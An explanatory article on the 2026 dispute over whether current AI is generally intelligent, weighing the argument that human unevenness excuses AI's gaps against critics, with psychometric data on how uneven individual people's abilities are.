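# Do gaps in an AI system's abilities disqualify it from being called generally intelligent?

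## The claim that current AI is generally intelligent, and the terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with the broad, flexible competence that people ascribe to one another. Definitions agree on little else. They differ on how broad and how good the competence has to be, so researchers and company executives can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Much of the disagreement concerns gaps, meaning abilities in which a system falls well below the people it is compared with. Today's leading systems help improve results in number theory but still fail at some things that most people find easy. People have gaps too, and a historian who cannot do algebra is still considered generally intelligent, so some conclude that gaps do not rule out AGI. Others hold that a few of the gaps in current AI, above all in planning, physical reasoning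 and learning from one session of use to the next, differ in kind from the gaps people have.

### The claims of 2026

On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the newest model behind ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI and that he personally believed the company had reached it. He ended the briefing with the words quoted in the title of Fried's report, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But he left it "up to the reader" to decide whether the model qualifies, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's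 AGI threshold".

In April, according to R&D World, Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years "in a way that is still going to be jagged", meaning still weak in places. He had never said that the gaps would close before AGI arrived, but he predicted that its minimum level of ability would be high enough for almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer.

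His company was more reserved. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account left the word AGI out of its launch posts and listed test results instead. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without hedging or defining the term. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. He had made much the same claim on a podcast in March, but then he used a modest test, which was whether an AI agent could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon faded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

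Others soon questioned these claims. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, as replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, which is a fair question because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. An incentive would affect how far to trust Huang, but it wouldn't settle whether he is right. ARC Prize, a nonprofit whose test OpenAI had cited at the launch, said that it was not claiming AGI. The AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*,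 that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is Astra's predecessor, so his trial is weak evidence about Astra.

By November the discussion had moved to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) presents the proof as settled, while Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) describes it as a claim. On 22 November Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here,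 and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "arriving".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that there is still no "level 5" self-driving car, which El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) describes as one that drives without human intervention in all conditions. LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds, by contrast, learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does with no training.

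### The two sides

People who say that AGI is already here distinguish the breadth of a system's abilities from how good it is at each one. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the first large language models were general though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived, because the models of the time did things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The models were trained to predict the next word of a text, but doing that well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and there is no fixed list of tasks one can give a system that has mastered language. A model can also use other programs where it is weak. On this view, the remaining gaps are in how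 well a system performs, people have similar gaps, and they don't make the system any less general.

Those who deny it see a large collection of skills rather than the one general ability that the other side sees. "AI does not have general intelligence," the AI researcher François Chollet told The Indian Express in the spring of 2026. "What it has is a lot of different skills." Also before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high test scores for real-world flexibility, which they say has always been central to the idea of AGI. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. Marcus considers the problem structural, since systems of this type often fail once a task departs from what their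 training covered. On this view, the gaps come from the way the systems work, so a person's weak subject is a poor comparison.

### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

Both sides rely on some technical vocabulary, and several of the arguments depend on where one term stops and the next begins.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a paragraph by repeatedly adding a token and running the computation again on the longer text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers run the model on huge amounts of text, such as encyclopedia articles, news stories and computer code, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through, for example, thousands of mathematics problems,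 and they adjust the weights to favor the methods that led to correct answers. After that, the weights do not change in ordinary use, however many conversations the model takes part in.

A session is one continuous use of a model, such as a single conversation. The context window is the amount of text or other input the model can take into account during a session. According to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, a Hebrew-language report on the launch, Astra's context window holds about 1.05 million tokens, and its training knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, four months before its release. If a user asks about something that happened in July, the facts have to be added to the context window, either by the user pasting them in or by the model looking them up. They are not stored in the weights when the session ends.

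A harness, the software that feeds a model input, stores its notes and carries out its actions, can preserve information between sessions. If it saves a note in one session and adds it to the context window in the next, the system retains the information even though the model has not changed. Does that count as learning? Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery tied AGI to the ability to go on learning and wondered whether written notes could be the end state. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a "scratchpad", so long as the system adapts to its user.

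A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar gamelike environments without instructions, and the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. An average, untrained person can solve the puzzles. In the spring of 2026, the leading AI systems could master none of them. In September, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that ARC Prize's standard harness deletes the model's internal reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions, while the other harness let Astra keep it. The weights were identical in both runs, so the score depends on the harness as well as the model. Anyone who uses a score to judge whether a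 system has a gap in its abilities therefore has to know which harness produced it.

### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave the unevenness of AI abilities its common name, "jagged intelligence", in a 2024 social media post. He wrote that, by human standards, AI does some things extremely well and fails catastrophically at others, "and it's not always obvious which is which".

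The Indian Express gives two examples. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

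Karpathy describes both a wide gap between the best and worst performance and failures that are hard to foresee. The unpredictability may well matter more to users. Most people would rightly trust an Olympiad medallist with the question about the car, but the same inference fails for a chatbot.

His explanation was that in the human brain, much of knowledge and problem-solving is "all highly correlated" and improves together from birth to adulthood. If he is right, people are only mildly uneven, and pointing to their unevenness does little to excuse a system that wins at the Olympiad and forgets the car. The excuse is stronger if a single person's abilities are much more uneven than Karpathy suggests. He made the remark in a social media post and gave no measurements, so it does not settle the question.

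### What the system must do, and compared with whom

Definitions of AGI differ, often implicitly, on whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and on which people it must match.

OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the company's principles, defines AGI by what a system can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How a system acquired its skills, and how much data that took, is irrelevant to this definition. The word "most" also leaves room for gaps, since a system could be very bad at some jobs and still qualify. ARC Prize, by contrast, wants to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently, according to the AGI Society. By that standard, a missing skill matters little if the system could learn it with a little practice, and a skill that took an enormous amount of training data counts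 for less than it seems to. The fixed weights therefore become a central concern, though they hardly matter under the Charter's definition as long as the system can do the work.

LeCun's example of driving shows how much judging intelligence by performance can differ from judging it by learning. Someone who goes by performance would ask only whether the car drives safely. LeCun was asking about learning, so he compared a 17-year-old's 20 hours of practice with the billions of hours of driving data that he says carmakers already have. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. The objection has merit, because anyone who defines intelligence by the speed of learning has to account for what the learner had already learned before the first lesson. For a teenager, that includes years of watching things move and moving around them.

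The second question is which people a system has to compare with, or what statisticians would call the reference class. The Charter says only "humans". A widely cited definition, quoted by Roytburg, is more specific and requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", so the comparison is with a single, fairly ordinary person. The usual definition of superintelligence is the most demanding. It compares the system with the best humans in virtually every field, a standard that no individual has ever met.

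It is easy to slide from one reference class to another. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. Laughing at the right moments in a film fits that standard, and so does mastering a new video game within hours. Writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar does not, since hardly any well-educated adult could do it. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, which seems right for at least the screenplay. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, may have set a similarly high bar. He told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing that he could not do himself, only faster. If the reference class is one capable adult, the second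 part of his complaint implies that Astra comes close to passing.

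## The argument from human unevenness, premise by premise

If the standard is one capable adult, an AI system's gaps look less damning, because every capable adult has gaps too. People who think that AGI has arrived often argue from this fact. In full, their argument has five steps:

1. Individual people are generally intelligent.
2. Every individual does badly at many cognitive tasks.
3. So general intelligence does not require competence at every cognitive task.
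4. The gaps of current AI systems do not differ from human gaps in any respect that matters to generality.
5. So those gaps do not disqualify current AI systems from being generally intelligent.

### How the steps fit together

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Suppose general intelligence required competence at every cognitive task. Anyone who was bad at even one task would then lack it, and since everyone is bad at some, nobody would have it. But according to step 1 people do have it, so the supposition is false. One generally intelligent person who is bad at one task would be enough to refute it.

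Some particular ability could still be essential. Perhaps every learner makes a small mistake in their driving test, and examiners sensibly pass people who make several, but it doesn't follow that they should pass someone who drives through a red light. In the same way, general intelligence might require the ability to learn from experience even if it doesn't require algebra, chess or a good memory for names. Nothing about AI follows from step 3 until somebody has compared the gaps of AI systems with those of people, so step 5 needs step 4.

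A pocket calculator shows why the argument needs that comparison. It multiplies faster and more accurately than almost anyone, but it can't hold a conversation, plan a journey or recognise a face. If pointing out that people have gaps too were enough, the calculator's gaps wouldn't count against it either. But step 4 is plainly false of a calculator. Generality depends partly on how much a system can do, and the calculator can do almost nothing except arithmetic, while the historian who can't do algebra can do thousands of other things. So the argument doesn't cover calculators, and anyone who applies it to a language model has to explain why the model is more like the historian than the calculator.

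Breadth is the obvious explanation, since a language model can do many things, but other respects may matter too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. They call these limits "central rather than peripheral", which amounts to rejecting step 4. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes a point like Karpathy's, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. A system might also fall between the historian and the calculator. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which far surpasses people in some areas and falls far below them in others.

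Even if all five steps are correct, they don't establish that any AI system is generally intelligent. Step 5 removes one objection to calling a system generally intelligent, but anyone who calls it that still needs evidence that it is.

### Turing on what machines cannot do

Defenders of current AI often trace their case to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing answered a family of objections he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities". His opponents granted that machines might do many things but insisted that no machine would ever do certain others, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, use words properly, learn from experience or do something really new.

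Turing replied that people rarely gave any support for such claims. He suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which served one narrow purpose and was useless for even a slightly different one. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the machines' limitations to small storage capacity, which engineers could increase.

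This argument is about whether the gaps will last, so it differs from the one about human unevenness, and Turing could have made it even if people had no gaps. It has partly aged well, since few people would now say that a machine can never "use words properly", though learning from experience is still in dispute. But his warning also applies to predictions that the remaining gaps will close, because the closing of some gaps is only weak evidence that the rest will.

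Elsewhere in his paper, Turing made another comparison with people that is close to steps 2 and 3. He was answering an objection based on a theorem of mathematical logic, which implies that for any digital computer there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that we "too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes.

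Turing came nearest to step 4 when he described his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Both are real disabilities, but they have nothing to do with thinking. He also tolerated intellectual weaknesses. In his sample conversation, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, claiming never to have been able to write poetry, then takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100.

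However, Turing's authority for claims about AGI is limited. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, observed that Turing's paper is about whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

### Two recent versions

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the comparison with people in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023, when the leading models still invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They admitted these flaws but wrote that fixing every flaw, "including those often exhibited by humans", would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project. In terms of the five steps, they were arguing that a standard that excludes people is the wrong one for general intelligence.

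"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares the AI models of its time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable beside today's machines, but it counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it with sequences, loops and conditional instructions. Later computers performed better without being more general. The comparison is helpful, but computer scientists can say exactly what makes a computer general-purpose, and nobody has an equally exact account of intelligence.

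Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offered five kinds of breadth instead: the topics a model can discuss, the tasks it can do, the media it can handle (such as text, images and sound), the languages it can use, and what they call instructability. A model has instructability if a user can describe a new task, or show a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it without further training. They gave this ability special weight because a model that has it isn't limited to a fixed list of tasks. It is also the reason their argument doesn't count the calculator as generally intelligent.

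Their claim covers only information tasks that someone can pose and answer in words and whose results someone can score, so it doesn't cover cooking or plumbing. They also conceded that exam results are weaker evidence of a model's abilities than of a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, whereas a model may have been tuned narrowly to the kinds of questions in the exam. They took this as a reason to design better tests. A critic could equally take it as evidence against step 4, because it implies that the gaps behind a good score are larger, or at least harder to foresee, in the model than in the person.

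In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, put forward the fullest version so far in the journal *Nature*. Erika Johnson, who described their article for the university, lists four things that they think general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of people. Chen complains that many people expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that". He concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

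The group defends step 4 one gap at a time. Language models sometimes present false information as fact, but people have false memories and cognitive biases, and nobody denies their intelligence because of these. People also lack some abilities of other species, such as an octopus's independent control of its eight arms, and this doesn't count against them either. Each reply shows that people have a gap that can be described in roughly the same way. The group only briefly addresses whether the two gaps are alike in frequency, cause or consequences.

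An unnamed contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks that human and AI gaps have different causes, and accused Chen's group of setting the bar low when it suits them. The group excuses AI from matching number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, because no human has mastered all these subjects. But AI has far more data, memory and energy than any human, and the contributor would expect a person with the same resources to do at least as well. The historian can say that life is too short to learn everything, but that doesn't excuse a failure at elementary algebra by a model whose developers trained it on vast numbers of textbooks. This is a serious objection to step 4 if the reason for a gap matters as well as its size.

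Chen's group starts from a definition that requires an AGI to manage nearly every cognitive task within the reach of "a human", but that phrase is ambiguous. If it means one ordinary person, ordinary people qualify easily. If the definition covers every task that some human can do, no individual comes close, and step 1 is false by the group's own definition. The argument works only on the first reading. Daniel Story, another contributor at Daily Nous, noticed a related problem. The group defines AGI by what humans can do, but when critics mention bodily skills, it dismisses the demand as an "anthropocentric bias".

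### Evidence for the label

Because step 5 only removes an objection, Chen and his colleagues also offer positive evidence, in three levels of increasing difficulty. According to Johnson, the lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues believe that the leading models have reached the first two levels and that the third is too much to ask, since few humans reach it.

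Many of the published replies dispute this evidence but not the comparison of gaps. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin asks readers to imagine a look-up table that lists a suitable response to anything a person might type. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is that it would answer well and nobody would call it intelligent. It would also have no gaps in conversation. If he is right, a lack of gaps doesn't prove that a system is intelligent, and we need to know something about how it produces its answers to judge whether it is.

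In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes that we judge by their output. He argues that we have no rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, but we do have one for language models, which is that engineers built them to predict tokens. But knowing that a model predicts tokens explains very little about how it arrives at a correct proof. Vannacci also asks for evidence that a known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour. By that standard, people might no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

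In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to test whether language models think by checking whether their text looks thoughtful, because developers design them to produce such text. He would say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law.

The philosopher Edward Feser would agree that gaps are compatible with intelligence, at least in people. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he identifies intelligence with the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. This capacity normally leads to skill at mathematics or languages, but immaturity or brain damage can block the skill in someone who has the capacity. By the same reasoning, Feser doesn't accept skill as proof of intelligence.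 He thinks that calculators and chess programs, which Chen's group counts as narrow intelligences, merely mimic intelligence, and that language models do the same more convincingly. His reason is that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. But he treats it as obvious that a system working on form alone could never grasp meaning, which is the point his opponents dispute.

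### Whether people are generally intelligent

Nearly everyone so far has taken step 1 for granted. Chen's group does so openly. In a passage Easwaran quotes, they call the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans coherent and interesting, but "too disconnected from most AI discourse" to pursue. Yet only weeks earlier, in December 2025, LeCun and another of the best-known people in the field had quarrelled about it in public. LeCun has since defended the view with three co-authors.

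Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in any task they choose, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They reply with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Computers play far better than he does, and it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

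According to this argument, evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, though chess is much easier to program. We seem general to ourselves because we judge by the tasks we can do and rarely notice the ones we can't.

The Carlsen example is weaker than it looks because it shows that people fall far short of the best possible chess, not that they can do few things. Someone who plays chess, cooks and writes poetry, all of them badly, still has broad abilities. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. If "general" just means "good at the things people are good at", then people are general by definition, and a standard based on what bats are good at could count people as narrow because they fail to navigate by echoes.

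Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from an exact definition. He proposes that an agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. A single task that some machine can learn and no human can would therefore show that people are not general. As candidates, he lists programs that have estimated what people look like from voice recordings, recovered passwords from the sound of typing, and predicted from retinal images whether someone smokes.

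Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. Nobody has tested this prediction. Yampolskiy takes an observed example from Chollet, who cites a 1996 study of routes through a set of points. When people had to find the longest route instead of the shortest, they did worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

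These examples strengthen step 2 because, if Yampolskiy and LeCun are right, people have some gaps that no amount of teaching would close. Without the examples, a critic of AI might say that people have gaps only because they haven't been taught, since the historian could presumably learn some algebra.

Everyone in this debate accepts that people are bad at many things, but they disagree about what to infer from it. Three statements can't all be true: that people are generally intelligent, that they have gaps they can't fill, and that general intelligence has no such gaps. Chen's group rejects the third, while Yampolskiy rejects the first. As he acknowledges, his definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, which is a serious drawback.

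### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. It rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

A small example shows why. Three inputs, A, B and C, are each labeled "yes" or "no". There are eight ways to assign the labels, and each is a function that a learner might face. The learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. If A is "yes" and B is "no", only two of the eight functions remain possible, and C is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The same is true whichever two labels the learner sees.

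The table shows two learners on all eight functions. The copier guesses that C has the same label as B, and the contrarian guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
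| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, no better than tossing a coin. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because two functions fit any pair of labels it sees, and its guess is right for one and wrong for the other. A learner that chooses between copying and contradicting is still a single learner, and it also gets four right over these eight functions. This counts against Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms.

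All this depends on giving every function equal weight. If A, B and C are three successive mornings and "yes" means the sun rises, the copier will be right every time and the contrarian never. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this point, notes that the theorem assumes a uniform spread over all possible problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe aren't spread uniformly. So the theorem rules out a learner that beats all others at every conceivable problem, but it doesn't rule out one that is very good across the problems the actual world presents, and step 1 is only the claim that people are learners of the second kind.

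Goldfeder and colleagues restate their point in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. That seems right, but this argument also applies only to a system that has to do everything.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction when he answered LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Elon Musk posted "Demis is right". Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the two men's view as holding that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any computer can. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

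LeCun and his co-authors deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They think people have neither. Even if the brain resembles a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people's limited memory, time and attention allow them to deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

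The rejoinder succeeds against the appeal to the Turing machine. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer could also carry out any computation, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Easwaran adds that when one machine imitates another by running its program, the intelligence may well lie in the program. But Hassabis can drop the appeal to the Turing machine and keep his distinction. Step 1 is only that people have the broad competence they ordinarily recognise in one another, and they can have that competence even if they can't solve most of the problems in an infinite space.

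Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is just semantics. They answer that words matter when they define the goal of a field, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim at imitating people, which they find far too modest. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it doesn't show whether people, or current AI systems, have the breadth that "general" usually refers to.

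### If nobody is generally intelligent

If the deniers are right and step 1 is false, the defenders of current AI lose their argument, because they can no longer point to people as proof that something can be generally intelligent and still have gaps in its abilities. Chen's conclusion that language models are generally intelligent insofar as individual humans are would still be true in a sense, but it would not show that the models have any general intelligence.

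Their opponents also lose an objection, because they can't say that AI lacks the general intelligence people have if people don't have it either. LeCun makes a different objection. According to The Decoder, he denies that current language models are intelligent at all, because he thinks real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. He and his co-authors propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't. Like ARC Prize, they judge a system by how it learns, but they specifically measure how fast. They would therefore treat slow learning as a serious defect but not an uneven profile, since they would happily leave protein folding to one AI and laundry to another.

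Someone can also accept step 1 without believing that AGI is here. Hassabis defended the generality of the human brain against LeCun, but a month later at Davos he said that today's AI systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

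## How uneven individual people are

The argument from human unevenness depends partly on how uneven people are, and psychologists have studied this for more than a century. They have found that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but that most healthy adults are still much better at some tests than at others.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, even when the tests are very different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and measure its strength by correlation. A correlation of 0 means that someone's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on another, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other score exactly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language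 models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If two tests scored this way correlate at 0.5, people who score 130 on one will average 115 on the other, which is still higher than most people score but only half as far above the average.

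Factor analysis is a statistical method for seeking a few underlying quantities that could account for a set of correlations. With cognitive tests, the largest is a general factor, or g, that contributes to every test. According to Ilić and Gignac, g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top. Below it are about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Each of these covers several narrow abilities in the bottom layer. Fluid reasoning, for example, includes reasoning with quantities. A person can therefore have a high general level, a mediocre memory and a particularly bad memory for numbers.

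Psychologists disagree about what the general factor is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a statistical summary of test scores from a single mental capacity that causes them. Spearman believed in something like the second, which he called "mental energy". His critic Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could correlate simply because each draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. She points out that abilities can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Such trade-offs are compatible with the positive manifold, since children who learn faster than their peers may also plan better.

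### Why people are uneven anyway

The general factor describes differences between people, so it can't show that any one person is equally good at everything. Suppose everybody is far better at recognising faces than at multiplying four-digit numbers in their head. The two skills could still correlate perfectly, as long as people ranked in the same order on both. An IQ-style score would hide this unevenness, because psychologists set the average for each test to 100.

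Individuals are uneven even when their scores are measured relative to other people's, because the correlations between tests are well below 1. Suppose someone takes ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. We can treat each score as the sum of a part shared by all ten tests and a part specific to that test, each accounting for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The shared part raises or lowers all ten scores equally, so it disappears when we subtract the worst score from the best. Only the specific parts remain, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

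If we draw ten independent numbers from a bell curve, the highest and lowest will on average be about 3.08 standard deviations apart. The expected distance between the person's best and worst scores is therefore

3.08 × √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 2.2 standard deviations, or about 33 IQ points.

A person who is exactly average in the part of ability shared across tests can expect a best score of about 116, higher than roughly 86% of people, and a worst score of about 84, higher than roughly 14%. A much more able person can expect the same spread around a higher level.

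The spread shrinks slowly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between the ten tests | Best-to-worst distance, in standard deviations | In IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 46 |
| 0.35 | 2.5 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 0.73 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expected distance between a person's highest and lowest scores also grows with the number of tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12 points for two tests and 42 for 25, simply because more tests give more chances of a very good or very bad result.

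Some of this spread is luck. Suppose a fifth of the variance on each test comes from chance factors such as lapses of attention and lucky guesses, which is plausible for the subtests of an IQ test. Only 30% is then left for lasting strengths and weaknesses, and the distance between the person's best and worst underlying abilities falls from 33 points to about 25, or 1.7 standard deviations, which is still a substantial gap.

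### What healthy adults score

"In healthy humans, there is always some variability," the neuropsychologist Victor Del Bene told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where he works. His patients may get up to 30 scores from a single set of tests.

*Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* reports results from six tests of the abilities people use to organise and control what they do. The best and worst scores were more than one standard deviation apart in 96% of participants, and more than two apart in 52%. For six tests that correlate at 0.5, the formula gives an average gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, so these people were, if anything, slightly more uneven than expected. The result agrees with earlier work by Schretlen and colleagues.

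Low scores are common too, as Binder, Iverson and Brooks describe in their 2009 article *To Err is Human*. Some neuropsychologists treat any score more than one standard deviation below average as abnormal, and about 16% of healthy people fall below that cutoff on a single test. In 2004 Heaton and colleagues applied this cutoff to 1,189 neurologically normal adults who had each completed at least 25 tests. Of these adults, 87% had at least one "impaired" score and 34% had five or more. Even with the cutoff at two standard deviations below average, 28% had at least one.

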